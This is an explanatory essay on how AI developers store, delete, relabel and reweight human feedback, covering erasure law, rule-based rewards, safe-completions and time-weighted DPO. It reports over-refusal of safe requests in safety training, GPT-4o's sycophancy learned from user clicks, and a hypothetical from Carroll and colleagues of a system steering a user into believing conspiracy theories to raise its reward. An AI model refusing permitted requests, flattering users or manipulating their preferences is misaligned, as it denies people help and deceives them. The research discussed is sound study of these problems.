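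A developer that keeps a table connecting feedback codes to accounts is therefore in the agency's position and can carry out deletion requests. If it has destroyed the table, the remaining question is whether the conversation itself identifies the user. Ordinary details can do this surprisingly quickly. Suppose a chat mentions a town of 20,000 people, a drug that one resident in ten takes, and a job that one in a thousand has. If these facts are independent, the expected number of matching residents is

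20,000 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 2.

One more detail, such as a child's age, would probably narrow the possibilities to one person. Anyone who knows the town could then recognise the user without seeing an account number.

In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), they follow the Court's approach, so one dataset can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2026) notes that they also recommend rechecking anonymised datasets periodically, because techniques for re-identifying people improve. A conversation that was anonymous when the developer stored it may not still be anonymous five years later, particularly now that language models can compare a person's writing and circumstances with public information about them. The EU is also debating changes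 to the definition of personal data in a legislative package, the Digital Omnibus.

Article 11 covers data that is still personal but that the developer can no longer match to the person asking. A company need not collect or keep identifying information just to answer requests. If it can show that it can't identify the person, the right to erasure doesn't apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. The law's preamble, reproduced in its British version in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 57 UK GDPR*, adds that the company should not refuse such information. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies can misread Article 11 as a general excuse for turning down requests.

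The most useful information for finding a piece of feedback is the conversation itself. A user who still has the ibuprofen chat in their history can send the developer its exact wording and date, and the developer can search the feedback store for the same text. If the user has already deleted the chat, they have lost the best way to find the other copy, though users who delete their chats are probably the ones who most want it gone.

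A developer could de-link feedback from users' accounts and still be able to delete it on request by giving the user a random code at the moment of rating and storing the same code with the feedback. The user could later send the code to have the record deleted. The code would have to stay on the user's device, because a copy in the user's account would let the developer link the feedback to the user again. People who changed phones might lose their codes, so the developer would still need a deletion schedule.

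### What regulators found in practice

The European Data Protection Board's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) describes how organisations across Europe handle erasure. During 2025, 32 authorities questioned organisations and received 764 answers, more than half of them from public bodies. Nearly two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. The answers came mostly from questionnaires, and technology companies made up a small part of the sample, so the results are indirect evidence about AI developers.

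The review found seven recurring problems. Many organisations had no proper procedure for requests, trained their staff poorly, told people too little about their rights or applied the exceptions without examining each case. The other three problems concerned retention periods, backups and anonymisation, which matter most for stored feedback.

Some organisations could not work out how long they needed different kinds of data. One took the longest retention period for any of its activities and used it for all of them. A developer would make the same mistake if it kept conversations for as long as it needed the labels, or kept labels for as long as it needed statistics about them.

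Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for deleting a person's data from backups and waited for newer backups to overwrite the old ones. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup can be unwise, since backups are meant to preserve data intact in case of an attack or a failure. It recommends that organisations keep track of erasure requests and reapply them whenever they restore a system. Otherwise, restoring a backup could bring back feedback that had already been deleted.

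Many organisations also anonymised data instead of deleting it. Some only masked part of a record or replaced a name with a code, which leaves the data personal. With rated conversations, a developer that only removes the account number from the ibuprofen chat has not carried out the deletion request if the text still identifies one resident of one town. This shortcut would be tempting because it is quick and keeps the pair available for training. The EDPB notes that in *Nowak* the Court understood erasure to mean destruction.

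A few authorities found organisations that confused closing an account with erasing a person's data. These organisations let users delete a profile or an app but kept the information in internal systems. A similar confusion arises when chatbot users delete a chat from their history but a second copy remains with their rating.

### Deletion rights in California and China

The California Consumer Privacy Act (2018) gives residents the right to have a business delete personal information it collected from them. The right does not cover information that someone else supplied, so a colleague whose illness is mentioned in another person's chat cannot use it, although they could request deletion in Europe. Since 2023 the law has also covered employees and contractors, so Californian raters have the same right over what they provide.

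California's exceptions are broader in one respect, because a business may keep information for internal uses that consumers would reasonably expect from their relationship with it. A developer could argue that someone who rates an answer expects the company to learn from the rating. That argument is plausible for the rating itself but weaker for the medical details earlier in the conversation. The law also excludes de-identified information if the business publicly promises not to re-identify it and contractually binds recipients to the same promise. The state's regulations are clearer than the European rules on backups, since they let a business delay deletion until it restores the backup or next uses it for a commercial purpose.

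China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) relies less on people requesting deletion. Article 47 requires companies to delete personal information on their own initiative when it has served its purpose, the retention period has ended or the person withdraws consent. If the company fails to act, the person can demand deletion. Article 19 limits storage to the shortest period necessary. If deletion is technically difficult, the company must stop doing anything with the data except storing and securing it. A feedback record that is hard to delete from a backup could therefore stay there as long as nobody trained on it. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services also prohibit providers from unlawfully keeping user inputs that reveal who the user is, and require them to handle deletion requests promptly.

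### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user in Dublin asks a chatbot how to talk to Conor, a colleague who has missed deadlines since returning from sick leave. The user presses thumbs-up on the answer. The developer copies the chat to its feedback store and sends it to a labelling firm, where a contractor compares the answer with a second one and prefers the second. Six months later, the user asks the developer to delete everything about the chat.

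The developer has a month from when the request arrives. It can find the chat in the user's history at once. If it has kept the key to the feedback store, it can also find the rated copy. Otherwise, it should ask the user for the wording and date, or search with the text in the chat history before deleting it. It must then look for other copies, such as the preference pair with the contractor's label and any rejection-sampling data built on the same prompt.

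The user has several possible grounds for deletion. If the developer relied on consent, the user has now withdrawn it. If it relied on legitimate interests, the request can serve as an objection. The conversation also mentions Conor's sick leave, which is health data the developer may never have been allowed to store. No exception seems to apply unless a court case or another law requires the developer to keep the record. The developer should therefore delete the user's messages, the thumbs-up and any reply that repeats personal details. In practice it would delete the whole conversation, including Conor's information.

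If Conor had made the request, the result might be different. He can demand that the developer erase the parts about him, but the rest of the chat belongs to someone who has not complained. The developer could remove his name, his illness and anything else that identifies him, and keep a general question about a colleague who misses deadlines. But Conor would first have to learn that the chat existed, and then give the developer enough information to find it.

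The contractor's label is no longer useful without the text. The contractor may still need proof of the work, so the developer can keep a record that this person completed one comparison on a certain day, without keeping the conversation. The developer must also tell the labelling firm to delete its copy. The firm might reply that the chat was never personal data in its hands because it didn't know who the user was, but that would be hard to maintain about a text that includes a colleague's name and the state of his health.

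Finally, the developer adds codes for the deleted records to the list of deletions it repeats after restoring a backup, and tells the user what it has done. The list should contain only codes, because including the text would create another copy of what the user wanted deleted.

A contractor's request to erase their own labels is easier to handle. The GDPR limits the storage of data in a form that identifies people, so once pay and quality disputes are over, the developer can remove the contractor's identity and keep the labels. A bare choice between two replies reveals almost nothing about the person who made it, though a long written comment might. Keeping the labels matters when the team is small. About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT, so deleting everything from one of them would have removed 2.5% of the labels on average. Removing only the name avoids that loss, but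 the developer can then no longer trace a careless rater's work or tell whether the same two people keep disagreeing.

Few contractors seem likely to request deletion. The European Data Protection Board found that contractors, employees and job applicants were less inclined than customers to request erasure. One reason may be that they depend on the company for work, which is a further argument for removing raters' names on a schedule.

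### Whether deletion skews the data

A developer might object that deletion on request leaves it with feedback from people who don't mind being recorded. If users with long-term illnesses delete their chats more often than others, they will gain privacy, but later models will learn less from them and may serve them worse.

The size of this effect depends on how many people request deletion. Suppose 10% of rated chats come from people with long-term illnesses, who prefer a direct medical answer 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers one 50% of the time. The direct answer then wins 53% of all comparisons. If 5% of the ill users' chats and 0.5% of the others' are deleted, its share falls to 52.9%. Even if half of the ill users' chats were deleted, it would fall only to 51.6%.

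Erasure requests are probably rare enough to keep most developers near the first of these figures. Most of the organisations in the EDPB's review had received no erasure requests in two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will get far more, but the skew depends on the share of stored records those requests cover. Feedback is also heavily skewed before any deletion, because so few users react to messages that those who never do far outnumber those whose feedback could later be deleted.

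Overall averages can hide losses on rare subjects, though. If a store has a hundred pairs about drug interactions and fifty are deleted, a reward model has noticeably less to learn from. The developer could double the weight of each remaining pair, which restores the subject's total weight but assumes that people who deleted their data had the same preferences as those who didn't. Someone who deletes a chat because the answer frightened them may well have judged it differently from someone who forgot about the chat.

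A shorter schedule reduces this problem, because it gives people less time to make requests. If people ask for deletion of a fraction λ of the stored records each year, and the developer keeps each record for T years, the share missing from the store at any time is roughly

λT/2,

since the average record is halfway through its term. With requests for 2% of records a year, a five-year store is missing about 5% of its records and a one-year store about 1%. Automatic deletion removes everyone's records at the same age, whether they are ill or well, so the remaining data leans towards recent conversations instead of towards people who never ask. The price is a smaller store, which again hurts rare subjects most.

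The people whose feedback developers most need may also be the ones who most often ask for deletion. Seven authorities in the EDPB's review noticed that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians made a disproportionate number of requests. Developers can partly replace the deleted feedback by paying people from these groups, or carers and specialists who know them well, to hold test conversations and rate the replies. Developers can agree with these participants in advance on what data to keep and for how long.

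## The view that old labels should be retired and replaced from written rules

A developer that has deleted old labels can pay people for new ones, or it can write down the norm behind the labels and have a language model apply it. People who favour the second option regard most labels as a by-product of the norm. For example, raters may have preferred referrals to a doctor in thousands of comparisons only because the developer told them to. If the developer now wants careful answers instead, it can rewrite the instruction and have the model generate new judgements, so it has little reason to keep the old ones.

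In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI worked this idea out in detail for safety training, where norms change often. They argue that human safety labels go out of date as guidelines change, and that raters fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. In one of their experiments, some raters judging replies about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Fixing such problems often means relabelling the data or collecting it again.

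### How a written rule becomes a reward

Mu and colleagues start from a policy that sorts requests into categories and assigns each category a type of response. The model should comply with some requests and give others a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. Users who talk about harming themselves get a soft refusal, which also acknowledges how they feel.

The team then splits the policy into 21 yes/no propositions about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology, criticises the user's values or gives a complete and accurate answer. Rules specify which propositions should be true for each type of response. A second language model, the grader, reads the conversation and the response and judges whether each proposition is true. Mu and colleagues chose narrow questions because they had observed that models are more accurate at answering these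 than at scoring a response against a whole policy.

The grader's probability of answering "yes" to proposition i is a number φᵢ between 0 and 1. The total reward for a response y is

R(y) = r(y) + w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … + wₙφₙ(y).

Here r(y) is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, and each w is a weight. The sum also includes five terms for broader classes, such as "ideal" and "disallowed", which the team computes from the propositions.

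Suppose an old reward model scores the refusal to the ibuprofen question 0.5 and a careful answer 0.2. The developer adds two propositions, "refuses" with a weight of −2 and "explains the interaction" with a weight of 1.5. If the grader is certain that the first applies only to the refusal and the second only to the answer, the refusal's total is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and the answer's is 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7. The answer now ranks above the refusal, although the old labels are unchanged.

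The team doesn't choose the weights by hand. For each of about 6,700 conversations, a model writes four responses of known quality. If the request calls for a refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. The rules determine the ranking, so nobody has to judge the responses. The team then adjusts the weights to reduce the following penalty for each pair:

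max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)).

The penalty is zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the other. Setting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's prompts. For comparison, the team also had experienced raters score four responses to each of the same safety prompts, giving roughly 27,000 ratings. Another advantage of the 518 labels, which Mu and colleagues don't mention, is that a change of norm doesn't make them outdated. Whether a reply contains an apology doesn't depend on what the developer thinks of apologies.

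### What the rules achieved

The researchers compared three large models without knowing which model had written which response. The test had 283 requests that a model should answer and 70 that it should refuse.

| Training | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

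The model with human safety labels was the safest of the three, but it refused about 15% of safe requests, including one about how to steal a base in baseball. The model with written rules kept most of the gain in safety and answered nearly all safe requests. On a larger set of unsafe prompts from public chat logs, an automated check classed 99.8% of responses as safe for the model with human labels, 96.0% for the model with rules and 69.3% for the model with neither.

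Part of the over-refusal came from how the team collected its human data. The first model trained on it refused every safe request in the test, because only a third of the examples for safe requests included a refusal that raters had marked down. The team added refusals to the rest by hand and trained again, and the table shows results for the retrained model. Better instructions might have closed more of the gap. Still, the team discovered the mistake only after a full training run, but it could correct a faulty grader prompt and apply the new one to all the data at once.

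In one experiment, Mu and colleagues trained a reward model on data that included outdated safety labels, and the resulting policy refused too often. Adding written rules made the policy safer and less likely to refuse, raising a combined score for the two from 87.7 to 94.2. With the rules but without the old safety labels, the score was 94.1. The outdated labels seem to have made no real difference once the rules were added. A developer could conclude that such labels are safe to delete, or that deleting them isn't urgent.

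However, the rules replaced only a small part of the feedback. Human safety labels made up about 1% of the reward model's data in the comparison run. The rest were judgements of helpfulness, which the rule-based model also relied on.

### Constitutions and specifications as sources of labels

Anthropic now uses a written constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, to produce labels for much more than refusals. According to the announcement of the current version, Claude uses the constitution to create training data for future models, including rankings of possible responses. If Anthropic amends the constitution, it can have Claude rank the responses again. *Claude's Constitution* calls itself the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims for all other training to be consistent with it. Taken literally, that is a reason to retire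 any old label that conflicts with the constitution.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and evaluation, usually up to three months ahead of how the models behave. The Spec is written mainly for people and leaves out many internal policy distinctions. For safety training, OpenAI uses more detailed policies for each kind of risk. The company acknowledges that training can lag behind changes to the Spec.

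OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the update also drops most style rules.

This trend towards broad values complicates the view that rules can replace labels. Mu and colleagues criticised earlier constitutions because a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. They got their results by asking whether a reply contained an apology. It is much harder to judge whether a reply "acts with care", another of the five values, and the answer depends more on the grader.

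### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's change of policy on refusals shows that one new norm can reverse many kinds of label. Under its earlier policy on illicit behaviour, a model refused outright if a request looked too much like a request for advice on wrongdoing. In an example from OpenAI, its o1 model reasons through the policy and then refuses in one sentence, in the prescribed style.

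Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. The model now gives as much help as it safely can, and what matters is whether its reply would make a harmful act materially easier. During training, two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and the final reward is the product:

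reward = helpfulness × safety.

A response can count as helpful by answering the question or by offering safe alternatives. Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a broad overview of well-known methods 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and a step-by-step guide 0.9 × 0 = 0.

The table shows what this does to four stored pairs.

| Request | Responses in the pair | Old winner | New winner |
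|---|---|---|---|
| How do car thieves usually work? | Bare refusal; broad overview | Refusal | Overview |
| How do I make a bomb? | Bare refusal; refusal with safe alternatives | Bare refusal | Refusal with alternatives |
| Exact settings for igniting fireworks, with no sign of bad intent | Full settings; refusal with safe alternatives | Full settings | Refusal with alternatives |
| How do I make a bomb? | Bare refusal; instructions | Refusal | Refusal |

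In the third row, the new policy is stricter than the old one. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse, supplied the settings when the request sounded innocent and refused when a rewording made it sound suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested consulting the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional. A developer that searched its stored labels only for excessive refusals would miss ones like this.

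The second row shows that rules also become outdated. In 2024, Mu and colleagues' own rules required a hard refusal to contain only the refusal. A year later, Yuan and colleagues' test gave a bare refusal the lowest of four marks for helpfulness. Rules are easier to update than a million preference pairs, because someone can find the outdated line and change it, whereas the pairs contain the same norm without stating it anywhere.

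There is reasonable evidence that the new norm is better. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the safety method and had three to five outside reviewers compare their replies to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers judged 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. The reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy, so their judgments are better evidence than the automated helpfulness scores, which penalised bare refusals by definition.

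### Relabelling, discarding and writing new responses

If a norm has changed, the simplest repair is to have a grader judge the old pairs again. But relabelling the whole store can add more errors than it removes. Suppose 2% of the labels are outdated and the grader picks the wrong response in 5% of pairs. Relabelling everything would raise the share of wrong labels from 2% to 5%. But if all the outdated labels concern one topic that makes up 5% of the store, relabelling only that topic would leave 0.25% of the store's labels wrong, assuming the rest were correct.

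Relabelling also requires at least one good response in the pair. Data from the years of strict refusals probably contains many pairs of a bare refusal and a dangerous answer. The refusal is still the better response, so the label isn't wrong, but relabelling can't teach a model to write a safe overview when neither response includes one. The developer has to keep the prompt, have its current model write new responses, and grade those.

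Some old labels can't be replaced from written rules because no current rule covers them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the October update removed sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and objects to OpenAI treating these as matters of style. If raters once preferred a reply because it showed curiosity, the new Spec has no rule for confirming or reversing that judgement, so the developer must either discard the label or keep it as evidence of what people like.

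A cruder method is to discard labels by batch. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, for the versions of Llama 3 that handle images, the team kept only recent batches of human preferences and dropped those that had become too far off-policy, for instance because the underlying model had changed. For text, the team favoured recent batches only for DPO. That makes sense, because DPO adjusts the probabilities of the stored responses themselves, and adjusting responses that the current model would hardly ever produce gains little.

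More recent methods handle this differently. Nie and colleagues' 2026 method keeps old labels and refreshes the prompts instead. Yuan and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage scores new responses from the model being trained, so the responses can't go stale. A developer can also keep old batches but give them less weight in training. However, selecting labels by age does little to address changed norms, because even a recent label can be outdated.

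Developers still need users' conversations for all of these methods. Relabelling requires the whole pair, and writing new responses requires the prompt. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on about 9,000 anonymised prompts from ChatGPT. A company could retire every thumbs-down it has received and still want to keep the conversations, including those about medical matters such as blood-pressure tablets.

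### What the grader learned from earlier feedback

Critics can reply that retiring old feedback doesn't remove its influence if the grader learned from it. Mu and colleagues' grader was a model fine-tuned on earlier examples of helpful conversations. Anthropic has Claude rank responses for its successors, so a habit that Claude picked up from old labels could affect how it interprets the constitution and reach the next model through those rankings.

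Defenders can answer that narrow questions leave little room for old habits, and that anyone can measure the habits that remain. Mu and colleagues' largest grader agreed with the researchers' labels 93.6% of the time on average. Agreement was 99.6% on threatening language but only 82.9%, its lowest, on whether an answer was complete and accurate. These figures may be somewhat too high, since the researchers had refined the prompts on the same labels. A grader trained with about 1/200 of the compute averaged only 74.8%.

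So the reply works for apologies and threats, but less well for answer quality. It also depends on keeping a small, current set of human labels to check the grader against, because a developer without any could not tell whether its grader was still applying an outdated norm.

### What raters know but can't write down

A rule can require a reply about ibuprofen to mention the interaction with blood-pressure tablets, but specifying the tone that keeps a worried person reading is much harder. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits behaviour that can be split into easily judged propositions, and that writing a good essay cannot be split this way. The human-trained reward model helped even on safety prompts. When the team removed its score and used the rules alone, the policy refused slightly more safe requests. OpenAI also accepts that explicit rules will never capture everything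 that matters about a model's behaviour.

Unstated preferences aren't always worth preserving, though. The raters who favoured the US hotline were following one, and so were the users whose clicks probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Few people would write "agree with me" as a rule for a chatbot. Having to state a norm exposes preferences that look bad when written down, so a developer can decide whether to keep them.

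The sensible compromise is to use rules for what the developer can state and human labels for the rest, as Mu and colleagues did. This narrows the case for retirement to labels that only applied an instruction, such as most judgements about when to refuse. Judgements of clarity or taste should be kept.

### Who writes the rule

Replacing labels with rules also gives more power to whoever writes the rules. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy. When users or raters supply the labels, their disagreement with the developer at least appears in the data. It no longer does when a grader applies the developer's rule instead.

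Defenders reply that paid raters were already following the developer's instructions, which were usually unpublished. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, lets any employee propose changes and has revised the document in response to public criticism. Mowshowitz could object to the loss of "Love humanity" because both versions were public, whereas outsiders can't see changes to a company's private labelling instructions. But OpenAI's own staff still give final approval. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, find little independent guidance on how to write such documents.

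Developers can also ask the public to help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic collected people's views through Polis, an online tool for finding points of agreement, and turned them into a constitution of 75 principles for training a model. Participants agreed on most statements, but Polis identified two groups with different opinions. Anthropic had to produce one constitution for both, whereas individual labels could have recorded what each group preferred.

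## The view that old labels should be kept with their dates and disagreements

A developer that keeps individual labels and records who gave each one can preserve the preferences of both of Anthropic's groups. Supporters of this approach would extend it to all old feedback, because they regard a label as a fact about a person at a particular time. Suppose a rater in March 2024, following that month's instructions, preferred a referral to a doctor over a careful answer about ibuprofen. That remains true after the developer changes its rules. Training on the label as if it described what people want now would be a mistake, but a developer can avoid it without deleting anything.

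For each label, the developer would store the date, the version of the instructions, the model that wrote the responses and a code for the rater. It would also keep every rater's judgement of a pair, not just the majority result. Nie and colleagues could pool their labels without most of these details because they kept their instructions nearly constant. A developer whose rules have changed several times needs them to tell outdated labels from contested ones. For example, if all the votes for a referral came before a change of instructions, those labels are probably outdated, whereas a split within the same week reflects disagreement among the raters.

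### Giving old labels less weight

Ordinary DPO assumes that one fixed set of rewards explains every label in the dataset. In *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2025), Son, Bankes and colleagues drop this assumption and propose non-stationary DPO. They let the reward of a response depend on the time t, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(a is preferred to b at time t) = σ(r(a, t) − r(b, t)).

The developer wants to know the rewards at the present time, T, but only has labels from earlier periods. Son and colleagues don't try to model how preferences moved in between. They train on all the pairs and count the older ones for less. If a rater in period t preferred a to b, the loss for that pair is

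−γ^(T−t−1) × log σ(β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b))).

Without the factor γ^(T−t−1), this is the ordinary DPO loss. γ is between 0 and 1, and the exponent is the pair's age in periods. A pair from the latest period, T − 1, has age 0 and weight 1. With γ = 0.95, the weight falls to 0.54 at age 12 and 0.29 at age 24. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

Suppose a developer has 100 pairs from 24 periods ago in which the referral won, and 40 new pairs in which the careful answer won. Without weights, the referral has 71% of the votes. With weights, the 100 old pairs count as 29, and the careful answer has 58%. The weights also limit the influence of outdated labels on training. If the model ranks a pair wrongly by a margin of 3, the pair's influence falls from 0.95 to 0.28 after 24 periods.

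### Tests with artificial drift

Son and colleagues tested their method on preference changes they had created themselves. One test used survey questions on global issues and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They spread 10,000 pairs over 100 time steps. The labels followed American opinion for the first 33 steps and German opinion for the last 33, with a gradually changing mix in between. Two other datasets moved from American opinion to Japanese and Brazilian opinion, respectively. The team kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points.

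They then tested a Llama 2 model on new questions, with labels from the final country. It ranked more than 60% of the pairs correctly after non-stationary DPO and about 55% after ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that ordinary DPO could learn the trend, made little difference. Dates therefore seem to help only if the training method uses them to weight the labels.

In another test, Son and colleagues labelled pairs with reward models instead of human opinions, using one model up to a certain time step and a different one after that. They varied when the switch happened and the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed. When the switch came late and most labels flipped, non-stationary DPO could be about 20 points more accurate than ordinary DPO. The two methods did about equally well when the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and also when there was no switch.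 Son and colleagues therefore recommend non-stationary DPO even to developers who don't know whether preferences have changed.

These results are encouraging, but nobody observed this drift in real raters. A developer that changes one rule might flip 2% of its labels, far below the level at which the method showed an advantage. The discount also applies to every old label, including those still correct. With γ = 0.95, 100 pairs about drug interactions spread evenly over 100 periods have the combined weight of about 20 new ones, so old feedback does much less to fill gaps on rare subjects. A developer could avoid this by discounting only labels on topics whose rules have changed.

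Son and colleagues' results also give some support to deleting old labels. In a small simulation, the team trained only on pairs from a recent window. With a well-chosen window, this was eventually about as accurate as non-stationary DPO, although it took more training steps and depended more on the exact setting. A developer that deletes labels on a schedule is in effect using such a window. With γ = 0.95 and equal numbers of pairs in each of 100 periods, the older half of the pairs has only 7% of the total weight, so deleting it would probably reduce accuracy only slightly.

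### Changed minds, noise and different raters

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices were repeated, and participants changed their answer to the same choice between 6% and 20% of the time on average. They did so more often in hard choices, where two or four factors favoured each patient, than in easy ones, where all but one factor favoured the same patient.

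Some participants came to rely on fewer factors over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Others seemed to change their answers more or less at random. Discounting old labels makes sense if people have reconsidered, but if their answers merely vary around a stable preference, an old answer is as informative as a new one, and discounting it wastes data. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell from choices alone why someone's preference changed, and need to collect people's reasons as well. Their participants were laypeople facing hypothetical cases over a few days, so the study can't show how much opinions about chatbots change over years.

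The time between an answer and its rating matters too. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports that participants often revised their first ratings after acting on a model's answer, especially their ratings of accuracy and relevance. The ibuprofen user might press thumbs-down on a refusal in the evening and change their mind the next day, after a pharmacist has explained the interaction. A developer with only the first rating would have an accurate record of a judgement the user no longer holds.

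Labels can also shift because different people were asked. Suppose raters over 60 prefer a referral 80% of the time and younger raters 40% of the time, and neither group changes its mind. If the share of raters over 60 falls from three quarters to one quarter over two years, the share of comparisons the referral wins falls from 70% to 50%. A developer that knew only the dates would mistake this for a change of norms and discount the earlier labels. To avoid this, it needs to know something about the raters.

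### Two datasets that describe their raters

Some public datasets keep this information. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one, for which researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants first completed a survey about their background, values and how they would instruct an AI to behave. The researchers then asked each person to hold six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community.

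Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software converted to a score from 1 to 100. They then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model, and afterwards explained what had been good or bad. A code links each score to the participant's survey answers. The British and American participants include samples chosen to resemble the census, but the dataset as a whole leans towards white, Western and educated people.

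Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger and covers more languages. Paid raters in five countries chose the best of four replies to their own prompts and to ones the research team supplied (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
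| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Written explanations | One per conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

PRISM participants wrote their own messages, so each prompt has only one rater and the dataset can't directly show how people disagree about the same replies. Community Alignment can show this, and it also includes written explanations, the kind of evidence that Keswani and colleagues found choices alone don't provide.

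Keeping dates and disagreements doesn't help if the replies people labelled were all alike. Suppose two people tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One would like comfort that draws on their faith, and the other would not. If every reply is secular, their labels won't reveal this difference. Zhang and colleagues found that this problem is common. When they sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a reply that favoured traditional values. When they asked the model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

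Old labels record a minority's preference only if an earlier model happened to write something the minority liked. Better notes about the raters can't fix this, because raters couldn't label replies that no model wrote.

### Training on a divided vote

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that reducing several judgements to one label destroys information and leads models to express false confidence about ambiguous cases. Keeping all the judgements doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that even reward models trained on every rater's label gave contested pairs score differences similar to those for pairs on which raters agreed.

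In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) changed the training method so that a model learns the distribution of opinions in a group. The model first predicts a stance, such as "somewhat good", and then writes a reply that expresses it. One part of the loss moves the probability of each stance towards its share in the group. The other part is ordinary DPO for a given stance, which teaches the model to prefer replies that express that stance over replies that express another. Labels from people with opposite opinions therefore no longer work against each other.

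In one example, 56% of people thought the European Union was doing a somewhat good job on climate change and 8% thought it was doing a very bad one. A model that matched the group would express the second opinion about 8% of the time. Yao and colleagues found that training with ordinary DPO made the model increasingly favor majority opinions over minority ones.

The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between the opinions of a small model, Pythia-2.8B, and survey results in three countries. The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical.

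| Training | US | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of preferred replies | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Yao and colleagues' method | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

The new method came closest in every country, but simple imitation also did fairly well, so much of the distortion came from DPO. The test had other limits. GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations from survey questions, and the team had to train a separate model for each country. The method also needs to know the stance behind each preference, which a thumbs-down doesn't provide.

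Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested a simpler approach on ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Most replies had two or more raters, who gave different scores on about 85% of those replies. Training on every rating reduced the toxicity of the models' replies by roughly 53% more than training on the majority's rating. Some of this gain may have come from having more data, since there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but only 1,761 replies, each with at most one majority rating.

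### Whether the newest preference should win

A developer that knows exactly how someone's preferences have changed still has to decide which of them to follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Whichever request the assistant follows, it overrides one of her preferences.

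Non-stationary DPO always favours the newer preference. This is reasonable because the people who use a model now are affected by its answers, while a rater from 2022 may never use it. Later judgements can also reflect experience, as when users revise a rating after trying the advice. However, Son and colleagues acknowledge that even their method gives future users a model that fits preferences from the past.

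The main argument against always following the newest preference is that AI systems can influence it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. Under his original preferences, the first exposure counts as −100. Once he believes the theories, each further exposure counts as +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that adds up his reactions scores higher by getting him to believe the theories. If a developer then gives Bob's latest labels the most weight, the next model will learn to supply more conspiracy theories.

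Keeping the original preference also has a problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If a therapy chatbot learns its goals while a user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging them when the user would otherwise have begun to question them. Retraining may not help, because a user whose opinions the chatbot has preserved will repeat them.

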